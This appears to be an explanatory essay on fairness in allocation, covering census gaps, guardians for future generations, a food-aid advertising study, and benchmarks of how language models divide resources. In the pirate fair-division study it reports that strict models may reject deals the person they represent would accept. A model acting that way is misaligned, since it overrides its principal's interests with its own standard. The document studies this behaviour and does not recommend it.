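Unlike a headcount-weighted objective, the American Endangered Species Act gives a species more protection when few of its members are left. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee to save a small fish called the snail darter. Congress exempted the dam the following year, so the fish's protection, like Nevada's veto over nuclear waste, lasted only until a national majority overrode it.

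### Standing in for the missing

When a census misses living people, the obvious remedy is to correct the count. The Australian Bureau of Statistics publishes adjustment factors for this purpose. The Northern Territory's factor is 1.064, which means its true population is about 6.4 per cent higher than the count. Such a factor corrects the regional total but can't show which settlements the missing people live in.

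Where a count is missing, a planner needs a default, and an old census figure is better than zero. A deliberately high estimate, such as 500 people, also gives a developer who wants a remote site a reason to pay for a proper count, whereas a default of zero gives the developer a reason not to survey the site. The risk is that high defaults will make uninhabited deserts appear populated and push hazards towards places where people live.

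Minimum guarantees avoid some of this guesswork. A limit on the radiation dose at a plant's boundary protects anyone who lives there, whether or not they appear in a database. Such limits can also cover people who do not exist yet. For Yucca Mountain, the US Environmental Protection Agency capped the yearly dose for a hypothetical person living nearby at 15 millirem for the first 10,000 years, and at 100 millirem from then until one million years after disposal. The rule allows people in the distant future to receive nearly seven times the dose.

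Other remedies give those missing from the count a representative. New Zealand has had reserved seats in parliament for Māori since the 1860s. The members who hold them answer to living voters, but the rest of parliament can outvote them. In 2017 the country also recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person, with one guardian chosen by the government and one by the local Māori tribes. Wales has a commissioner for future generations who can review decisions and make recommendations but can't block a project. Hungary created an independent ombudsman for future generations, then merged the post into a general human rights office in 2012.

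That lack of accountability is the main objection to proxies. Rivers and the unborn can't dismiss a bad representative as voters can, so a guardian may promote their own opinions instead. Cochran and Bodde show how easily this could happen even with honest guardians. Both want to preserve equal opportunity for future generations, but one would hold nuclear waste to a strict standard of its own, and the other would relax that standard if it led to more coal burning. Choosing one of them as guardian would therefore largely decide the policy.

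But without a guardian, the planner's own views still shape the decision, including the view that the missing party counts for nothing. A narrower mandate would leave less room for the guardian's own opinions. The guardian could defend interests that nearly any future person would have, such as clean water, and could have the power to delay a project and demand a published answer, but not to veto it. Appointing two guardians who disagree would make it harder for either to pass off a personal view as the wishes of the unborn.

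The case for having a proxy guess what missing people want is much weaker when those people can speak for themselves. For example, a planner could ask each of the 25 Canadian reserves and settlements that refused permission for the census how many people live there and whether the community objects to the project.

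## Which rules people and language models choose

Planners can ask people which rule should settle such decisions, as well as how much they stand to lose. Researchers have studied the choice of rule with surveys and experiments, and more recently have given language models similar choices. In one American survey, most people would accept a smaller total to treat two groups more evenly, but most of them also favored several people over one.

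### Food-aid adverts in San Diego

GetCalFresh, a website that helps Californians apply for food aid, finds applicants mainly through online adverts. In San Diego County, 23 per cent of adults below the poverty line mainly speak Spanish at home, but Spanish speakers made only about 7 per cent of the applications under Google's default budget allocation. Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues ran English and Spanish adverts at alternating times of day in autumn 2020 to compare their costs (*Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*). An application through the Spanish campaign cost 1.4 times as much as one through the English campaign under one of Google's bidding methods, and 3.8 times as much under the other. One possible reason is that fewer people search for food aid in Spanish.

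A service that maximises applications per dollar counts every applicant equally but spends less on people who are expensive to reach. The same thing happened to the remote household whose solar power took up more of the line. More than 100,000 poor people in the county mainly speak Spanish. They are not a sparse population, so the cost of reaching them explains their low share better than their numbers do.

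GetCalFresh spends about $400 a day on these adverts. Under the costlier bidding method, that budget would bring in roughly these numbers of applicants:

| Budget spent on Spanish adverts | English speakers per day | Spanish speakers per day | Total | Spanish speakers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 3 | 39 | 8% |
| 20% | 30 | 5 | 35 | 14% |
| 42% | 24 | 7 | 31 | 23% |
| All | 7 | 13 | 20 | 65% |

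The 42 per cent plan matches Spanish speakers' share of the poor population, if results change in proportion to spending, as Koenecke and colleagues assume. It brings in four more Spanish speakers and 12 fewer English speakers a day than a plan that spends nothing on Spanish adverts, so the total is a fifth lower.

Koenecke and colleagues then showed plans like these to Democrats and Republicans across the United States, told them about the 23 per cent figure, and asked them to choose between pairs of plans. Of the 1,532 people who passed the attention checks, about 630 saw trade-offs based on real advertising costs, and the rest saw hypothetical ones. The plan with the most applications was the favourite of about 26 per cent of Democrats and 46 per cent of Republicans when the trade-off was smaller, and 27 and 48 per cent when it was larger. A majority in both parties therefore preferred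 to give up some applications. Far fewer supported affirmative action in the workplace (56 per cent of Democrats and 12 per cent of Republicans).

The size of the trade-off made almost no difference, which suggests that few people were weighing it carefully. *Effectiveness, efficiency, and equity tradeoffs in public programs* (Meier, 2023) also finds that citizens generally judge equity and efficiency intuitively, without making explicit trade-offs. Some respondents may also have assumed that 23 per cent was the correct answer, and Koenecke and colleagues acknowledge that people may have chosen what they thought the researchers wanted. The survey was in English and did not specifically recruit people who receive food aid.

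Some of the support for maximising applications may also have come from a preference for English speakers. When English speakers cost more to recruit in the hypothetical plans, Republicans were still the most likely to choose the plan that recruited the most English speakers.

### One person against several

The majority went the other way on a different question in the same survey. Koenecke and colleagues asked whether respondents would rather recruit one Spanish-speaking applicant or several English-speaking ones, three in one version and six in the other. Most respondents in both parties chose the option that recruited more applicants.

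Koenecke and colleagues argue that this wording is poorly suited to policy questions. If each applicant had a fixed value, the best plan would always be at one end of the range, because any reason for moving the first dollar to Spanish adverts would also apply to the last. Many respondents chose a plan in the middle, so they seem to have cared about the balance between the groups as well as the number of people in each.

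Part of the reversal may simply reflect the different ratios in the two choices. In the table, moving the whole budget to Spanish adverts gains 10 Spanish speakers and loses 29 English speakers, or about three lost for each one gained. The direct question in that version of the survey set six English speakers against one Spanish speaker, so someone could consistently accept the first exchange and refuse the second.

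People also favor the larger group when lives are at stake. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat* describes a survey in which members of the public chose whether to send a lifeboat to one person or to five, a choice much like Taurek's drug case. The overwhelming majority sent the boat to the five, whereas Taurek would have flipped a coin.

People rate lotteries poorly in medical triage too. In *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, respondents rated the fairness of different ways to allocate ventilators. Treating the patients with the best chance of survival got the highest average rating, 5.0. Treating the youngest first scored 4.4, treating the sickest first 4.2, and a random draw came last at 2.4. The high score for treating the sickest first suggests that many people see some merit in both maximising survival and helping the worst-off, although a hospital with one ventilator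 may have to choose between them.

After the advertising study, GetCalFresh changed its budget so that Spanish speakers' share of applicants would roughly match their share of the poor population. That decision may matter more to the people the adverts reach than whether the survey measured a stable principle.

### Choosing without knowing your place

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will have in it. Harsanyi used a similar idea to defend the sum rule, but Rawls expected people behind the veil to give priority to the worst-off.

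In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger and McKee (2023) report five studies in which 2,508 participants, who had a real stake in their answers, chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group with harvesting. Participants who did not know their own position in the group were more likely than those who did to choose helping the worst-off. The researchers note in Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI* that this fits Rawls's prediction. According to the 2023 paper, they asked about principles instead of individual decisions partly because the public can evaluate a principle more easily than a large dataset of cases.

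Reasoning from behind a veil of ignorance can also lead people to choose the option with the larger total. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias in resource allocation during the COVID-19 crisis* (2021) reports two studies, with 414 and 1,276 participants, on who should get a scarce ventilator. The veil made participants more willing to save younger patients, who could expect to gain more years of life. Older participants, who had opposed this before, came to favour it.

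These results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a ventilator would give a 25-year-old another 50 years and a 65-year-old another 15. Someone with an equal chance of being either patient can expect 25 extra years if the hospital saves the younger one, 7.5 if it saves the older one and about 16 if it flips a coin. But someone who wanted to help whoever would otherwise have the shorter life would also save the 25-year-old. Choosing the 25-year-old therefore doesn't show whether a person follows the sum rule or a rule that favours those with the worst lives overall.

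The harvesting result is also hard to apply to a large population. In a group of four, someone who doesn't know their position has a one-in-four chance of being worst off, while in the siting example the chance of living in the valley is about one in 200. A person might want protection against the first risk but accept the second. The researchers told PsyPost, in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, that they had tested a single harvesting scenario and would like to see other uses of AI and a wider range of cultures.

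### Letting people set the objective

Whether people support a rule is a separate question from whether they accept software applying it. Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, asked American parents how schools should allocate scarce tutoring. The parents rated predictive algorithms as fairer than the traditional alternatives, which included administrative rules, lotteries, petitions from families and professional judgement. Their views differed by class and politics. University of Portsmouth's *Ruled by robots* describes an experiment on redistributing earnings in which people tolerated reasonable departures from their own ideals but reacted very negatively to decisions that matched no established principle of fairness.

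One way to make the objective more acceptable is to build people's views into it. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, propose asking each person how much they dislike inequality, as well as what they would gain from each item. Each person's value for an allocation then becomes:

value = own benefit − *a* × average amount others are ahead − *b* × average amount others are behind

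Each average covers everybody else, counting as zero anyone who is not ahead or, in the other average, not behind. The controller maximises the sum of these values. Shirali and colleagues prove that the resulting loss in ordinary total welfare grows at most in proportion to people's dislike of inequality, however many people there are. But an individual can do much worse, because in some cases one person's benefit shrinks by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of participants.

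The method would not protect the valley, because adding up everyone's dislike of inequality still gives the larger population more weight. If everyone in the siting example had *a* and *b* at 0.5, the top of the range that Shirali and colleagues study, the total loss would be about 10,050 with the facility by the city and 7,980 with it in the valley. The facility would go by the city only if *a* and *b* added up to more than about 1.53. Each city resident compares themselves with 100,499 other people, of whom only 500 live in the valley, so the valley's misfortune barely affects how much inequality they see.

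### Twenty models sharing out work

Unlike the optimisers that schedule power repairs, language models can allocate resources without a written objective. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, each of which handed out questions to 12 recipients over about 100 rounds. A recipient earned one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, and longer answers cost more. The benchmark treats each question as a chance to work, so recipients who get more questions count as better off.

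score = (1 − Gini) × (points earned ÷ total cost)

The Gini index is zero if every recipient gets the same number of questions, and rises as the distribution becomes more unequal. If some recipients share all the questions equally and the others get none, 1 − Gini is the fraction of recipients who get any. For example, if six of the 12 recipients shared all the questions equally, the fairness figure would be 0.5.

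| Who allocates the questions | Fairness (1 − Gini) | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule: fewest questions so far | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Simple rule: highest returns so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, the best model | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Grok-4 | 0.62 | 34.9 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

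Only five of the 20 models beat random choice: two versions of DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-K2, Hunyuan-TurboS and Claude Sonnet 4. Both simple rules in the table beat all 20 models. A model's popularity in ordinary conversation was a poor guide to its score. GPT-5-High and Gemini 2.5 Pro were near the top of a well-known chatbot ranking but took the last two places here.

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models lean strongly utilitarian. All 20 distributed the questions much less evenly than random choice did. But maximizing only the total return could have produced 122, and no model returned more than 69. Grok-4 did worse than the first simple rule on both fairness and return, so neither aim can explain its choices.

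Shi and colleagues offer a better explanation for some of these results. They gave the models a public rating of each recipient at the start, and several of the models that scored badly relied more on those ratings than on how the recipients performed. On this explanation, the inequality came from relying on the initial ratings rather than from maximising output.

The comparison with the simple rules was also somewhat unfair to the models, because the rules used running totals while each model's prompt included only the three most recent turns. A model with a full record of who had received what might have done better.

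The recipients were themselves language models, with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, and they answered trivia and mathematics questions. There is little reason to think such a model benefits from receiving another maths problem. An allocator that aimed only to get the questions answered efficiently would have been acting sensibly, so its behaviour may not predict how it would allocate jobs or medicine among people.

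### Shorter answers and stronger prompts

Most of the models explained their reasoning before choosing a recipient. When Shi and colleagues limited responses to a single sentence, the models distributed the questions less evenly and got higher returns. DeepSeek-V3's fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45, which is like going from about seven recipients sharing the work to between five and six. A company that shortened a model's answers to save money could change who receives what without meaning to.

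Shi and colleagues also added persuasive messages to the instructions for ten of the models. Promising a reward for equal distribution or threatening a penalty for inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average, while presenting fairness as a social standard or as a value in itself raised it by only 0.02 or 0.03. Claude Sonnet 4 responded most strongly to the threat, which raised its fairness by 0.23 and lowered its return by 17.9. It is difficult to say that a model has a particular rule when a sentence in the prompt can change its choices this much.

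### Refusing an expensive treatment

*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) appears to have found the opposite leaning. It gave 11 models 208 cases about patients with rare diseases. Each case offered two medically defensible actions that served different values, and the models had to answer with a single letter. When one action stood for justice, the models chose it 57 to 70 per cent of the time, more often than they chose any other value. Those choices fell under equal distribution more often than under either priority for the sickest patients or priority for those with poor access to care.

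Zhao and colleagues define "equal distribution" by asking whether a very expensive therapy, such as one costing $2 million a year, is justifiable when it takes a disproportionate share of the budget. Suppose that money could give one patient ten more years of healthy life, or give 100 other patients half a year each. A model that refused the expensive therapy would be choosing equality under this definition, but also the larger total, 50 years instead of 10. Shi and colleagues might have called the same decision utilitarian.

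The person who loses in that case belongs to a small group with a costly need, so spending equally can be just as hard on such people as maximizing the total benefit. A rule based on need could favour them, even though it would produce less health overall for the same money.

Zhao and colleagues also report that the models' choices varied with who made the decision. The odds that a GPT model would favour a patient's autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual decided as when a committee did, and 3.7 times as high when a medical team decided as when a committee did. But the researchers did not compare otherwise identical cases with different decision-makers. Committees usually appeared in disputes about shared resources, and individuals in disputes about a patient's own care, so the type of case could explain much of the difference.

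### Social budgets

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany. They ran each model six times per country in April 2026 and compared the 48 resulting budgets with approximate real spending.

| Area | Real share of social spending | Models' average share |
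|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 40–45% | 15% in Spain, 14% in Germany |
| Health | About 27.5% | About 19% |
| Employment | About 5.5% | About 11% |
| Housing | About 2% | About 9% |

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models follow public debate, which features housing and unemployment more than pensions. The averages combine very different results. For Spain, GPT-4o gave pensions 7.9 per cent and Claude gave them 25.6 per cent. DeepSeek's share for health in Spain ranged from 7 to 24 per cent across runs of the same prompt.

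Some of the gap probably comes from mismatched categories. The prompt included funding for education, justice and the environment, but the real shares that Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán list for pensions, health, families, unemployment, disability and housing add up to between 85 and 102 per cent on their own. A model that funded schools would have had less left for pensions than the benchmark did, even if it agreed with existing policy on everything else. Real spending also isn't a test of fairness, since past governments may have spent too little on housing.

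The models never gave more than 1 per cent of the budget to unaccompanied child migrants or to the integration of ethnic minorities. The researchers see this as under-representation of politically sensitive groups. But there were 72 categories, so an equal division would have given each 1.4 per cent. The prompt set Spain's budget at $390 billion, so if the country had 20,000 unaccompanied children, 1 per cent would come to $195,000 each. Whether a small share is generous depends on how many people it has to cover, and the study doesn't compare spending per person.

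### Judging your own share

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the same fair-division questions that 150 people had answered. In each question, four pirates split ten items, which they could value differently. One pirate valued the whole treasure at $236 and received a trophy and a jacket worth $73 to that pirate. This was more than a quarter of the total, so the division was proportional from that pirate's point of view. Envy-freeness is a stricter standard, which requires that no pirate prefer another's bundle to their own.

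People and models ranked these standards similarly, but most models were much stricter than people. The figures below are for divisions that were proportional or somewhat short of proportional.

| Who judged the share | Found it acceptable when they saw only their own items | Found it acceptable when they saw everyone's items |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 77% | 73% |
| Phi-4-14B | 36% | 69% |
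| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 14% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 33% | 19% |

Han and colleagues warn that a stricter standard is not necessarily safer. When items can't be split, an envy-free division may not exist, and a model that insisted on one could reject a deal that the person it represented would have accepted.

When Han and colleagues let participants swap bundles, all the models took a mutually beneficial swap in more than 80 per cent of the cases where one was available, while people did so in fewer than half. A substantial fraction of people also made swaps that helped another pirate at their own expense, which most models never did. Because each model was speaking for one of the pirates, these results don't establish that models favour efficiency. A model that won't give up its own share could still allocate generously between other people.

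The wording also affected which standard the models applied. Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models usually compared it with a quarter of the total or with what the others had received. When asked whether to swap, their reasoning was mostly about their own gain, unless the division was already envy-free.

### Why the tests disagree

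These studies disagree partly about labels, as the $2 million therapy shows. Shi and colleagues measured how evenly the models distributed questions, while Zhao and colleagues classified individual choices by the value each seemed to serve. In the budget study, a model could look biased against pensioners just because it differed from current policy. None of these results can be converted into α, the measure of inequality aversion.

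The tasks also differed. Shi and colleagues' models made a long series of decisions, received the results and could compensate for earlier decisions. Each rare-disease case involved a single choice. The pirate cases gave the model its own stake in the outcome, which an independent planner would not have.

Answer length alone cannot explain the difference. Shorter answers led Shi and colleagues' models to make less equal choices, but Zhao and colleagues allowed only one-letter answers and still found a preference for what they called equality. Repeating the rare-disease test with models that can explain their reasoning first would show whether the results change.

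Language models can give conflicting answers when a moral scenario is reworded, even under the same ethical theory. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) gave three small models differently worded versions of the same moral scenarios, including conflicts between fairness and efficiency. They translated the answers into logical statements and compared them in pairs. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78 per cent, depending on the scenario and the ethical theory. Some versions slightly changed the moral emphasis, so a different answer was not always a mistake. Larger models may also be more consistent.

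### Testing group size directly

None of these studies changed the number of people in a group while keeping each person's gain or loss the same. The closest is the question about one Spanish speaker and three or six English speakers, but everyone in it had the same thing at stake. The studies also don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would choose, because the newest model in any of them was GPT-5.6-Terra.

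The siting example could be a more direct test. A researcher would keep each resident's loss and the valley's population fixed and vary only the city's population. Under the sum rule, the facility goes to the valley once the city has more than 40,000 people, and a higher α raises that threshold. The researcher could therefore estimate α from the city population at which a person or a model switched to the valley.

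Changing the price of land in the valley, or giving its residents a lawyer, would show whether the allocator was also responding to money or power. Repeating the test in different words would be essential. If a model switched at 40,000 when the prompt gave only figures, but at 200,000 when the prompt described one of the valley's families, the wording would matter more than any rule the model seemed to follow.
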